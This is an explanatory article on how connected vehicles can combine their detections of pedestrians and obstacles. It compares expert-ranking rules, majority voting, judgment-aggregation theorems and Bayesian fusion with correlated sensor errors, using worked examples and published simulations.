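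For 20 vehicles, the two-expert chart needs 38 question nodes, while a complete chart has more than a million. Saidi and colleagues count this as an advantage over majority voting, but a car's computer can also tally 20 votes almost instantly. They also expect their method to need fewer messages, because only the experts' beliefs have to reach the group. The reduction may be small on the road, since V2X messages go to every receiver in range anyway, and vehicles would also have to exchange their attributes to find out which ones are the experts. The charts may be more useful before a car is sold, when engineers can use them to check what a rule does for every combination of beliefs.

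### Five vehicles at a crosswalk

The main worked example has five vehicles at a four-way intersection, with identical cameras that each cover 100 degrees. The first attribute is the number of pixels the pedestrian occupies in the camera image, which falls with distance. The second is the share of the crosswalk within the camera's field of view. In the paper, the statement is "The pedestrian crosswalk is free", but the value 1 means that a pedestrian was detected. The table therefore shows whether each vehicle detected a pedestrian.

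| Vehicle | Pedestrian there? | Pedestrian's size in the image (pixels) | Share of crosswalk covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 3,766 | 66.7% |
| 1 | Yes | 1,271 | 53.3% |
| 4 | Yes | 915 | 60.0% |
| 3 | No | 748 | 22.2% |
| 5 | No | 0 | 26.7% |

Vehicle 2 dominates all the others. Vehicles 1 and 4 are incomparable, and both dominate Vehicles 3 and 5. Whichever of Vehicles 1 and 4 comes second in the list agrees with Vehicle 2, so the two-expert rule corrects Vehicles 3 and 5. The three-expert rule also corrects them if the list starts with 2, 1 and 4. It fails on two other paths, presumably because each includes only one of Vehicles 1 and 4, which leaves Vehicle 3 with two experts instead of three. Saidi and colleagues rank Vehicle 3 above Vehicle 5, although they are also incomparable, but this makes no difference here.

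A simple majority gives the same answer, by three votes to two, so the example illustrates the rules but doesn't show which is better. The paper also gives a nine-vehicle example with two sets of beliefs, and the majority is right in both, by five to four and six to three.

Vehicle 5's camera has no view of the pedestrian, who occupies zero pixels in its image, yet its "no" counts as much as the vote of Vehicle 3, which had 748 pixels. If two more vehicles arrived with the same view as Vehicle 5, the majority would declare the crosswalk empty by four to three, even though the new vehicles had added no information. The two-expert rule would still give the right answer, and so would the majority rule if vehicles without a view could answer "unknown".

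A further problem is that the pixel count requires a pedestrian. A vehicle that has detected nobody can work out how large the pedestrian should appear only from a position that another vehicle reports. If Car 3 falsely detects a pedestrian two metres in front of its bumper, it becomes the closest car to the supposed pedestrian and gets the best score on this attribute because of its mistake. The share of the crosswalk covered does not depend on any vehicle detecting a pedestrian.

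### The simulation

To compare the rules on larger groups, Saidi and colleagues simulated 20 vehicles, each with two attributes set to random percentages. Vehicles with better attributes had lower error rates. They generated up to 100 sets of random beliefs, called configurations, and tested every rule on the same sets. At the start, 52.7% of the beliefs were wrong.

| Rule | Corrected errors | Introduced errors |
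|---|---|---|
| Most-expert | 50.4% | 3% |
| Two-expert | 50.8% | 2% |
| Three-expert | 46.7% | Somewhat higher |
| Four-expert | 33.35% | Somewhat higher |
| Gravity-point | Probably 25.6% | 30% |
| Majority | 8% | 50% |

The paper labels the 25.6% as individual errors, but the figure makes sense only as corrected errors. If the percentages are shares of all beliefs, the two-expert rule left 3.9% of beliefs wrong (52.7 − 50.8 + 2), and the most-expert rule left 5.3% wrong.

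Corrections become rarer with three or four experts because all of them have to agree. Introduced errors should become rarer too, since every expert would have to be wrong at once, but they rose slightly. This may be because the first run of three or four matching beliefs can occur far down the list, where the vehicles are less accurate, and then determine what every vehicle below it believes.

The same effect may explain why a second expert helped so little. On these figures, the top vehicle was wrong about 5% of the time. If the second was about as accurate and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 0.25% of the time, so most of the 2% must have come from lower-ranked pairs.

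The figure for the majority rule can't be right as a share of all beliefs. Only 47.3% of beliefs were right at the start, so no rule could turn 50% from right to wrong. If every vehicle adopts the majority's answer, the limit is lower still:

- Corrections happen only when the majority is right, and then at most half of the beliefs are wrong. To correct 8% of all beliefs, the majority must have been right in at least 16% of cases.
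- The other 84% of cases contained the remaining 44.7 points of wrong beliefs, which leaves at most about 39 points of right ones to spoil.

The 50% may be a share of the beliefs that were right at the start, which would make it about 24% of all beliefs. In that case, the majority rule would still have done more harm than good, but about 68% of beliefs would have been wrong at the end instead of 95%.

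### A reliability score with a doubtful optimum

Saidi and colleagues also sum up each rule in one number, called collaborative reliability:

R = (unchanged errors + introduced errors) / (unchanged errors + corrected errors)

R is the number of errors after sharing divided by the number before, so lower is better and 1 means no improvement. If a rule corrects every error and introduces none, R is 0, but the paper gives the best possible value as 0.5.

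That would be correct if the first term in both lines counted all the initial errors instead of only the unchanged ones. The two-expert rule would then score (52.7 + 2) / (52.7 + 50.8) = 0.53, which fits the values near 0.5 that the paper reports. The printed formula gives 3.9 / 52.7 = 0.07. Both versions fall below 1 when a rule corrects more errors than it introduces, so either one shows correctly whether the rule helped. But a reader who takes 0.5 to mean that half the errors remain would badly underrate the two-expert rule. The paper also swaps its formulas for a correct and a wrong belief, so these may all be mistakes in the write-up rather than the simulation.

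In a second experiment, the researchers varied the quality of the group.

| Error rates of the vehicles | Result |
|---|---|
| 80% to 95% | R above 1 for every rule |
| 26% to 90% | R above 1 for every rule |
| Low for some, up to almost 64% for others | Two-expert rule best, with R near 0.5 |
| 0% to 22% | Majority and gravity-point rules slightly better than two-expert |

The second row is surprising. Under the most-expert rule, every vehicle adopts the top vehicle's belief, so the group's error rate becomes that vehicle's error rate. If that was 26%, sharing should have helped. One possible explanation is that the top vehicle in the list was not the most accurate, which can easily happen when no vehicle is best on both attributes.

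Saidi and colleagues regard the third group as the most realistic, but they offer no supporting measurements from real vehicles. Which group is most realistic matters because counting votes works better in the fourth group, where every vehicle is right at least 78% of the time.

### Why majorities sometimes fail

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet explained why voting can work well. His jury theorem applies to a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. If voters make errors independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, a larger group (with an odd number of voters) is more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. Three voters who are each right 80% of the time have a correct majority 89.6% of the time. Twenty-one voters who are each right 60% of the time have a correct majority about 83% of the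 time.

When voters are right less than half the time, the theorem works in reverse, and adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. At 47.3%, the average accuracy in the simulation, a majority of 21 equally accurate voters is right only about 40% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 29%. The simulated vehicles were not equally accurate, but their low average clearly put voting at a disadvantage. In the detailed results, the majority rule scored about 1.5 or worse in configurations where at least half the beliefs were wrong. These scores are hardly a test of the rule, because the majority is wrong by definition when more than half the beliefs about a statement are wrong.

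Most cars at a real intersection could be wrong if they treat everything they can't see as empty. As in the simulated roundabout, each car sees only a small part of the area, so most would report no pedestrian at a typical spot even when one is there. They would be wrong because they can't see the spot, not because they misjudged it, so a sensible vote would leave them out.

Independence is a harder problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters' errors are linked whenever they have a common cause, even if no voter influences another. At the crosswalk, one van misleads both Car 3 and Car 4, and heavy rain or a detector used in many cars could mislead the whole group. The entry describes a more realistic theorem in which circumstances sometimes mislead most voters. Larger groups still do better, but how often this happens limits their accuracy.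 If something misleads most cars in one situation out of ten, even a majority vote among a thousand cars will be right only about 90% of the time.

### When the best-placed vehicle should win

Condorcet also assumed that voters are equally accurate, but the accuracy of vehicles around a crosswalk varies widely. Suppose Car 1 is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, so they should all follow Car 1. If the other two are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 93% of the time, which is better than Car 1 alone.

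The best rule for independent voters, when both answers are equally likely beforehand and both kinds of error cost the same, is a weighted vote. A voter who is right with probability p gets the weight:

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

A vehicle that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, compared with 1.39 at 80% and 0.41 at 60%. Two vehicles at 60% have a combined weight of 0.81 and can't outvote the one at 90%, but two at 80% can, with 2.77. Following the most accurate vehicle and taking a majority vote are therefore two extremes of the same rule. Following the most accurate vehicle is best when it outweighs all the others combined, and a majority vote is best when the vehicles are about equally accurate.

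A weighted vote can be more accurate than either the best voter alone or a simple majority. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) gives an example with five voters in which a simple majority does worse than the best voter, but a vote that gives a weight of 1/3 to each of the two best voters and 1/9 to each of the others does better than both. Under these weights, the two best voters decide if they agree, and a majority of the other three decides if they don't. If the two best are each right 90% of the time and the others 60%, a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time and the weighted vote 92.7%.

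The two-expert rule works similarly. With the same five accuracies, the last vehicle in the list is right 92.2% of the time, almost as often as under the best possible rule, even though the two-expert rule uses only the order of the vehicles and no probabilities. This example supports the rule more strongly than the simulation does, because every voter in it is right more often than wrong. The top two vehicles gain nothing because they keep their own beliefs.

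How often the expert rule or the majority rule is best depends on how much the voters differ. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) found that, under certain assumptions about how expertise varies, the expert rule is far more likely than the majority rule to be the best one, especially in large panels. *Expert Rule Versus Majority Rule*, a follow-up, cites estimates by Nitzan and Paroush for five voters whose accuracies are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. The majority rule was best in only 2.2% of cases, and the expert rule in 19.9%. The rule that was most often best, in 22.9% of cases, gave the most accurate voter two votes, the next three one each, and the least accurate none. These figures only count how often each rule is best, so a rule with a low figure may still perform almost as well as the best one.

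Even when vehicles are equally accurate, a simple majority may not be the best rule. *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design* (2026), which is about choosing between experiments, shows that majority voting is generally not the best rule if one answer is more likely beforehand, if one kind of error is more common than the other, or if one kind is more serious. All three apply at a crosswalk. Detectors may miss pedestrians more often than they report ones who aren't there, and hitting someone is far worse than braking unnecessarily.

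Raya, Papadimitratos and colleagues (2008), in *On Data-Centric Trust Establishment in Ephemeral Ad hoc Networks*, compared following the most trusted report, following the majority, and compromises between the two. They simulated a car that receives 10 or 50 conflicting reports about an accident, each with a trust level that depends on factors such as the sender's type and distance from the event. Following the most trusted report worked poorly when few reports were false, but comparatively well when most were. This fits the findings of Saidi and colleagues, in which following experts worked best in mixed groups and following the majority worked best in good ones. Under realistic conditions, weighted voting and two methods based on probability or degrees of belief did better than both extremes, though none of the three was best in every scenario.

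### Does a better position mean fewer errors?

All of this assumes that the receiver can correctly rank vehicles by accuracy. In the simulation by Saidi and colleagues it can, because the program calculates each vehicle's error rate from the same attributes that determine its rank. The simulation can therefore show how well the rules use a good ranking, but not whether distance and coverage would produce a good ranking on the road.

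Researchers commonly assume that vehicles closer to a hazard judge it more accurately. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) simulates vehicles whose chance of misjudging a hazard rises in proportion to their distance from it. It also compares nine earlier methods for deciding whether an event reported in a vehicle network is real, four of which give more weight to senders near the event. Those four rely on positions that senders declare themselves, and none of the four was tested with false positions.

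Cars closer to an object usually detect it better, as the lidar scores at different distances show. But the detector matters too, and in the dark a distant car with a good lidar may well do better than a near one with a cheap camera. The best-placed cars are also likely to make the same mistakes. If two of them are side by side, use the same detector and face the same low sun, the second may add almost no information.

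Saidi and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They say the two-expert rule beats the majority only if better attributes mean fewer errors, and that following experts brings little benefit when the vehicles are similar in quality. They call the choice of attributes crucial and want engineers to work out how each type of sensor performs at each distance. Since more attributes make the ranking more complex, they recommend finding the few that matter for each application. Saidi adds that the ranking changes as vehicles move. Car 1 may be the top expert now but face away from the crosswalk two seconds later. She expects no single rule to suit every situation.

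Their main reply to supporters of voting is that consensus methods usually treat all members as identical, which vehicles are not. They concede that majority voting has a certain fairness and can work well in practice. They also suggest, without proof, that experts could help when more than a third of the beliefs are wrong. Classical methods for handling unknown faulty members (Byzantine faults) break down at that level. The comparison favors their approach, because the classical methods have to work without knowing which members are reliable.

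Better measurements alone would not solve the problem the van creates. A receiver could work out how much of the crosswalk each car can see by calculating the shadows behind reported objects. Car 3, behind the van, would then score zero for coverage and Car 2 close to 100%. But Car 3 is closer to the pedestrian, so neither car dominates the other. Car 3 could still come second in the list and cause Car 4 to treat the crosswalk as empty. To prevent this, the receiver would have to exclude cars that cannot see the crosswalk before it ranks the rest.

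## Distance thresholds and statements that depend on each other

Voting and expert rules need beliefs that are true or false, but a car's sensors measure distances, angles and speeds. Software turns a measurement into a belief by comparing it with a limit, which produces a threshold statement such as "the object is less than 45 m from the stop line". Planning software often needs a yes-or-no answer like this, for example to decide when to start braking. But the comparison discards most of the measurement, and a group of cars can vote for several statements that cannot all be true.

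### From a distance to a yes or no

Cars can compare their beliefs about a distance only if they measure it from a common point, such as the stop line. A statement about the distance also needs a time. If a car is 46 m from the line and approaching at 14 m/s, "less than 45 m" is false now but becomes true about 70 ms later, probably before the sender's next message.

A common starting point costs some accuracy, because a sensor measures from the car that carries it. Suppose Car 1 reports an object 42 m from the stop line, with a standard deviation of 3 m from its sensor. If the error is normally distributed and Car 4 knows nothing else about the object, the probability that the true distance is below 45 m is:

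P = Φ((45 − 42) / 3) = Φ(1) = 0.84

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. Car 1 also has to know its own distance from the stop line. If its position has a standard deviation of 1.5 m, the combined figure is 3.35 m and the probability falls to 0.81. Car 4 may instead want to know whether the object is less than 45 m from itself. If it again calculates 42 m, and its own position is equally uncertain, both position errors count:

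σ = √(3² + 1.5² + 1.5²) = 3.67 m

P = Φ(3 / 3.67) = 0.79

The belief is "true" in all three cases. It would also be "true" for an estimate of 44.9 m, where the probability is about 51%, and for an estimate of 10 m, where there is practically no doubt. A receiver that gets only the belief cannot distinguish these cases.

This matters when cars disagree. Suppose Car 1 estimates 42 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, while Cars 2 and 3 each estimate 46 m with a standard deviation of 4 m. In a vote, "less than 45 m" loses two to one. Merging the distances by inverse variance gives 42.4 m with a standard deviation of 0.9 m, so the statement is true with a probability above 99%. A receiver that has the distances should therefore merge them before comparing the result with the limit.

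One advantage of voting is that, for an odd number of cars, a majority vote on a threshold gives the same answer as comparing the median (the middle estimate) with that threshold. Dietrich and List (2026) explain in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that the median is the only value that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low. The median is also robust against wild estimates. If three cars report 42, 43 and 420 m, the average is 168 m but the median is 43 m. Inverse-variance merging does not protect against the 420 m estimate if the car that reports it also states a small error.

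### Beliefs that flip near the limit

Suppose a cyclist is waiting exactly 45 m from the stop line, and each new estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 m. Half of the estimates fall below 45 m, so the belief changes with half of the messages on average. At ten messages a second, it changes five times a second, and a car that brakes whenever the belief is "true" would brake and release repeatedly. Tracking software smooths the estimates, which makes these changes rarer, but they can still happen.

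Adding a margin on both sides of the limit helps by creating two separate limits, whereas moving the limit to 44 m would only move the problem to cyclists who wait at 44 m. With a margin of 2 m, the belief becomes true when the estimate falls below 43 m and becomes false again only when it rises above 47 m. Between the two, the car keeps its current belief. Engineers call this hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds. For the cyclist at 45 m, each estimate now has a 2.3% chance of changing the belief, so a change occurs about every four seconds. With a margin of 3 m, a change occurs about every 74 seconds.

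The margin delays real changes a little. A car approaching at 14 m/s takes 0.14 seconds to cover the extra 2 m. Less obviously, the margin also makes the belief depend on past estimates. Suppose Car 1 has tracked an object from 60 m down to 44 m, while Car 2 first detected it at 42 m and has tracked it back out to 44 m. Both now have the same correct estimate, but Car 1 still stores "false" and Car 2 "true". To avoid such artificial disagreements, cars can share distances and let each receiver apply the two limits after merging them.

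A margin can also reflect which mistake is worse. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012) describes how inspectors, whose measurements are also uncertain, can choose acceptance limits that balance the risk of passing a product that doesn't meet its specification against the risk of rejecting one that does. In the example with a standard deviation of 3 m, a car needs an estimate below 40.1 m (45 − 1.645 × 3) to be 95% sure that the object is closer than 45 m, and an estimate above 49.9 m to be 95% sure that it is farther away. If the object is a hazard, the cautious choice is to treat it as close until the estimate passes 49.9 m.

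### Several limits on one distance

A car may slow down for objects closer than 50 m and brake for those closer than 30 m. A majority vote on both statements cannot produce a contradiction. Let N₃₀ and N₅₀ be the numbers of cars, out of n, that accept each statement:

Every car that accepts "less than 30 m" also accepts "less than 50 m", so N₃₀ ≤ N₅₀.

If N₃₀ > n/2, then N₅₀ > n/2.

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves a more general result. Suppose the voters can stand in a line so that, for every statement, all who accept it are on one side of all who reject it. With an odd number of voters, the majority's view on every statement matches the middle voter's. Since that voter's beliefs are consistent, the majority's are too. For distance limits, the line orders the cars from shortest estimate to longest. With an even number of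 cars, the two in the middle may disagree on a statement, in which case the vote on it is a tie.

The guarantee holds only if the same cars vote on both statements, and lost messages can prevent this. Suppose Cars 1 and 2 place an object at 25 m, and Cars 5 and 6 place it at 55 m. Car 4 receives beliefs about the 30 m limit from Cars 1, 2 and 5, and "less than 30 m" wins by two to one. It receives beliefs about the 50 m limit from Cars 1, 5 and 6, and "less than 50 m" loses by two to one. Car 4 believes the object is closer than 30 m but not closer than 50 m. A sender can prevent this by putting all its beliefs about an object in one message, or by sending the distance.

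### Majorities that contradict themselves

Statements about different quantities can clash even when every message arrives. Suppose the cars agree that Car 4 needs to brake if, and only if, an object is in its lane and less than 30 m beyond the stop line. Three cars vote:

| | Object in lane | Closer than 30 m | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Car 2 | Yes | No | No |
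| Car 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each car's beliefs are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars first described this pattern in courts, where three judges who decide each question by majority may find that a contract was valid and that the defendant broke it, but that the defendant isn't liable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, the philosopher Philip Pettit named it the discursive dilemma because it can affect any group that must take a position on several connected questions.

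With more premises, majority votes on them can contradict even a unanimous conclusion. Suppose braking also requires that the object is solid, and each car rejects a different one of the three premises. Each premise then has a two-to-one majority, although all three cars conclude that no braking is needed.

Numerical estimates have the same problem. Suppose three cars estimate how far an approaching vehicle is from the stop line, how fast it is going and when it will arrive. Their estimates are 24 m at 8 m/s (3 seconds), 40 m at 10 m/s (4 seconds) and 42 m at 14 m/s (3 seconds). The median distance and speed are 40 m and 10 m/s, which imply 4 seconds, but the median time is 3 seconds. Dietrich and List give a similar example with economic forecasts, in which averages also fail.

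A vehicle that follows experts can still end up with contradictory beliefs. Under the two-expert rule of Saidi and colleagues, a vehicle adopts a belief when the two vehicles ranked directly above it agree on it. Suppose the cars in the table rank in the order 1, 2, 3. Cars 1 and 2 agree that the object is in the lane, so Car 3 adopts that belief. They disagree about the other two statements, so Car 3 keeps its own beliefs that the object is closer than 30 m and that no braking is needed. Car 3's beliefs, which were consistent before, now contradict each other. Saidi's earlier paper requires that rules for combining beliefs never turn consistent inputs into an inconsistent result. The two-expert rule fails that requirement if the cars apply it to each statement separately.

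### The theorem of List and Pettit

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem goes far beyond majority voting. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more members who judge at least two independent statements, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. Each member's beliefs are complete (for every statement, the member accepts either it or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from the accepted statements). The theorem concerns rules that meet three conditions:

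- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of such beliefs.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which set of beliefs.
- Systematicity: the group's belief about a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

No rule that meets these conditions can guarantee that the group's beliefs are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

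The table of three cars shows why. Let P be "object in lane" and Q be "closer than 30 m". Two cars accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the negation of "P and Q". By anonymity and systematicity, statements with equal support get the same result, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it must accept "P and Q" by completeness, which implies the P it rejected. The proof extends to larger odd groups by adding members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. In even groups, "P and Q" and its negation can have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

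Requiring a two-thirds majority, or any other fixed share, therefore cannot solve the problem unless one of the requirements is dropped. Later theorems use weaker conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one by Dietrich and List that does not require anonymity and lets the rule differ from statement to statement. It requires only that the group's belief about each statement depend solely on the members' beliefs about that statement, and that the group accept whatever all members accept. If the statements are sufficiently connected, the only rule that meets these conditions is to follow the same member every time.

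### Ways out

List and Pettit examine which conditions a group could give up. If it gives up anonymity, it can follow one member on everything, as in the most-expert rule. The group's beliefs are then as consistent as that vehicle's, but the group also adopts that vehicle's mistakes.

A group can also give up completeness and accept a statement only if a large majority supports it. For k statements, the majority must be larger than (k − 1)/k. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject any one accepted statement, so at least one member accepts them all, and they cannot contradict each other. With three statements, the majority must be larger than two-thirds, so in a group of three cars, all three must agree. In the braking example, no statement or negation gets that much support, so Car 4 gets no answer.

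Another option is to choose the consistent set of beliefs that disagrees least with the members' beliefs, counted statement by statement. In the braking example, this produces a three-way tie between the beliefs of Car 1, Car 2 and Car 3, each of which has four disagreements in total with the other two. The group therefore still needs a tie-breaking rule, such as braking when in doubt.

The most practical option is to give up systematicity by having the group vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results. In the example, Car 4 would then brake, whereas a vote on the conclusion alone would let it drive on.

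Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, calculated how often each method goes wrong. They assumed that every voter judges each premise correctly with the same probability, and that all judgments are independent. The table gives their results for 11 voters in terms of braking. The false alarms are for the harder case, where one premise is true and the other false.

| Accuracy on each premise | Dangers missed, vote on premises | Dangers missed, vote on conclusion | False alarms, vote on premises | False alarms, vote on conclusion |
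|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43.2% | 83.4% | 18.6% | 2.8% |
| 75% | 6.8% | 33.5% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 0.9% | 0.03% | 0.02% |

Voting on the conclusion misses more dangers because a car must be right about both premises to recognise a danger. A car that is right 75% of the time on each premise is right on both only 56% of the time. At 70%, it is right on both only 49% of the time, so by Condorcet's theorem adding cars makes the majority more likely to miss the danger.

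Alabert and Farré proved that voting on premises is better whenever a miss counts at least as much as a false alarm. With 11 voters who are right 75% of the time, voting on premises remains the best of the methods they compared until a false alarm counts almost seven times as much as a miss. This favours voting on premises for braking, where a miss can kill someone.

In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz found cases where voting on the conclusion is right more often than voting on the premises. These cases involve few voters, low accuracy and a conclusion that is rarely true, and the last of these certainly applies to emergency braking. In their model, if three cars each judge a premise correctly 60% of the time and each premise is true 10% of the time, voting on the conclusion is right 91% of the time, compared with 85% for voting on the premises. But it misses 70% of real dangers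 instead of 58%. A car that never brakes would be right 99% of the time, so overall accuracy is the wrong measure here. They also show that voting on the premises is always better at reaching the right answer for the right reasons.

These models assume more independence than exists on the road. For example, a car behind a van may fail to detect the object and so reject both premises. But one reason to prefer premises does not depend on the models. The other cars may not know Car 4's speed, brakes or route, which affect whether it needs to brake. They can still judge where the object is, and Car 4 can use that to work out whether to brake.

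Car 4 can also merge the reported positions before it forms any beliefs. If it derives "in lane" and "closer than 30 m" from one merged position, and the need to brake from both, the three beliefs cannot conflict. But it should not turn probabilities into beliefs one at a time, because that can create a conflict even when no other car is consulted. If each premise has a probability of 70% and the two are independent, the probability that both are true is only 49%. A car that accepts every statement with a probability above 50%, and no others, would accept both premises and reject the conclusion.

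### Using contradictions to correct detections

A car can also use contradictions to find its own detector's mistakes, because at least one of the contradictory beliefs must be wrong. The system in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares detections with the behaviour of nearby vehicles. It needs no V2X messages because the car watches those vehicles with its own six cameras.

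Neural networks first produce a map of the surroundings, detect whether the car faces a red light, and classify what each nearby vehicle is doing, such as turning left or changing lanes. The software then looks for groups of at least two vehicles that did the same thing in nearly the same place within 20 seconds. Finally, a logic program applies rules with exceptions. If a group of vehicles is crossing in front of the car, the car's light is probably red. If several vehicles change lanes at the same spot, there is probably an obstacle ahead, unless a nearby intersection explains the manoeuvre. When the rules and the detector give different results, the system uses the result from the rules.

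The researchers tested the system on eight recordings from four towns in the driving simulator CARLA, with 100 or 200 other vehicles and some bad weather. The rules raised the accuracy of red-light detection by 5 to 56 percentage points. The share of red lights detected was 5% to 41% without the rules and 21% to 99% with them.

The detector was so poor, though, that almost any correction would have helped. The number of frames with a red light follows from the published accuracy, precision and recall. In three of the eight recordings, always answering "red" would have been more accurate than the corrected system. In one of them, it would have been right 78% of the time, compared with 67% for the corrected system and 24% for the detector alone.

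A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers added noise to the traffic-light detector and applied the rules only when its uncertainty was high. In four recordings, accuracy rose from 61–79% to 83–96%. Precision stayed above 93% throughout, so the improvement did not come from labeling every light red.

When a stopped vehicle blocked the road, the detector alone found it in 23% to 93% of frames, and the system with rules found it in all of them. This result is weaker than it looks because every frame contained an obstruction and every recording contained a group of vehicles changing lanes, so the test could not produce a false alarm. In a harder test with animals, which were absent from the detector's training, the detector alone found none. The system with rules found them in 29% of the relevant frames in one town and 33% in another, without false alarms. Kimbrell and colleagues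 write that their research proves 100% accuracy is possible, but their only perfect scores come from the stopped-vehicle test.

The rules also count a driver who copies another as independent evidence. If one driver swerves for no good reason and the next does the same, the two are enough to form a group, and the system infers an obstacle. But the first car to reach a real obstacle has no car ahead to learn from.

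## Weighing reports by probability, and keeping "unknown" apart from "no"

A majority vote gives every car the same weight, and an expert rule can ignore all but the best-placed cars. A receiver that knows how often each sender is wrong can use every report to calculate a probability instead of a yes or no. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. For example, a probability of 75% gives odds of 3.

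### Multiplying the odds

Each report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of this report if the statement is true / probability of this report if it is false

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Car 4 starts with even odds that a pedestrian is on the crosswalk. Car 1, which is right 90% of the time, reports a pedestrian. It would do so 90% of the time if someone were there and 10% of the time if not, so its report multiplies the odds by 9. Two other cars, each right 70% of the time, report nobody, and each multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7:

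odds = 1 × 9 × (0.3/0.7) × (0.3/0.7) = 1.65

P = 1.65 / (1 + 1.65) = 0.62

The majority reports an empty crosswalk, but a pedestrian is probably there. A third "no" of the same kind would lower that probability to 0.41.

The logarithms of these ratios are the weights in the best weighted vote, so here both methods choose the same answer. But Car 4 now also has a measure of how close the decision was.

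A single accuracy figure is a simplification because a detector has two error rates. If a detector misses 30% of pedestrians but reports one on only 1% of empty crosswalks, a detection is far stronger evidence than a non-detection, because a detection multiplies the odds that a pedestrian is present by 70 and a non-detection multiplies them by 0.30.

The result also depends on the starting probability. If somebody is on the crosswalk only 5% of the time, Car 1's report alone gives a probability of 0.32 instead of 0.90. Antonopoulos and colleagues started every cell of their simulated roundabout at 50% and reset it at each time step. *Perception System based on Cooperative Fusion of Lidar and Cameras* (Dimitrievski, Van Hamme and Philips, 2022) instead starts from how common pedestrians are in its data and carries each result over to the next time step. This uses more of the available information,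 but a reflection that causes a false detection in ten consecutive images would count as ten separate observations.

### When a van blocks the view

Car 3 is behind the van, so it will detect nobody on the crosswalk whether or not somebody is there. Its report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the odds unchanged. If both "no" reports in the example came from cars behind the van, the probability should stay at 0.90. Antonopoulos and colleagues apply this in their software by using equal likelihoods for every cell outside a car's view.

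A "no" from a car with a partial view is some evidence that the crosswalk is empty, but weaker evidence than a "no" from a car with a full view. Suppose the van hides half of the crosswalk from a car that is otherwise right 90% of the time, and a pedestrian is equally likely to be in either half. If somebody is there, the car reports nobody 50% of the time, mostly because the pedestrian is in the hidden half. If nobody is there, it reports nobody 90% of the time. If the chance of a pedestrian was 50% before the report, the car's "no" lowers it to 36%, compared with 10% for a car that can see the whole crosswalk.

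Dimitrievski and colleagues tested the complete loss of a source, using one car's lidar and six cameras. They learned the likelihood ratios by comparing each detector's scores in places with and without road users. When they switched off the camera images, their system scored a mean average precision of 0.595, the same as the lidar alone. A system that merges the sensor data before detecting objects had performed better than theirs with working cameras, but fell to 0.247 without them. They did not test gradual faults such as a dirty lens, which are harder to handle because the receiver may not detect them.

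### Errors that cars share

The method assumes that the receiver knows the error rates and that the errors are independent. If Car 1 is really right only 75% of the time, its report multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 9, and the probability in the first example falls from 0.62 to 0.36. Poor positioning can also make a good detector wrong about a particular spot. When Antonopoulos and colleagues gave the simulated cars position errors with a standard deviation of 2 m, the precision of six cars together fell from 0.87 to 0.70, slightly below the 0.74 of one car alone.

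The second assumption fails when cars run the same detector. If the three cars that report nobody always make the same mistakes, their reports count as only one, and the probability that someone is there is 0.79 instead of 0.41.

Real detectors usually share some of their errors but not all. If two cars are each wrong with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ (0 if independent, 1 if identical), then:

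P(both wrong) = p² + ρ p (1 − p)

If two cars are each wrong 10% of the time, the chance that both are wrong is 1% when their errors are independent and 6.4% when the errors have a correlation of 0.6. Starting from even odds, one detection gives a 90% probability that the object is there. A matching detection from the second car raises this to 99% if the errors are independent, but only to 93% if they are correlated.

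A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for simple image classifiers, as Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) found in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help …?* They trained pairs of neural networks to recognise handwritten letters or the contents of small photographs. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks learned from the same images, and 0.57 to 0.66 when they learned from separate sets. Using different architectures hardly changed the correlation. These tasks are much simpler than driving, so the figures may not carry over to cars, but they show that separately built networks can fail on the same images.

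Even a tiny correlation between two systems' failures matters when failures are rare. Two independent systems that each fail once in 10,000 cases fail together once in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.01, they fail together about once in a million. Gottschalk and colleagues also calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes roughly as much test data as proving the safety of the whole system directly.

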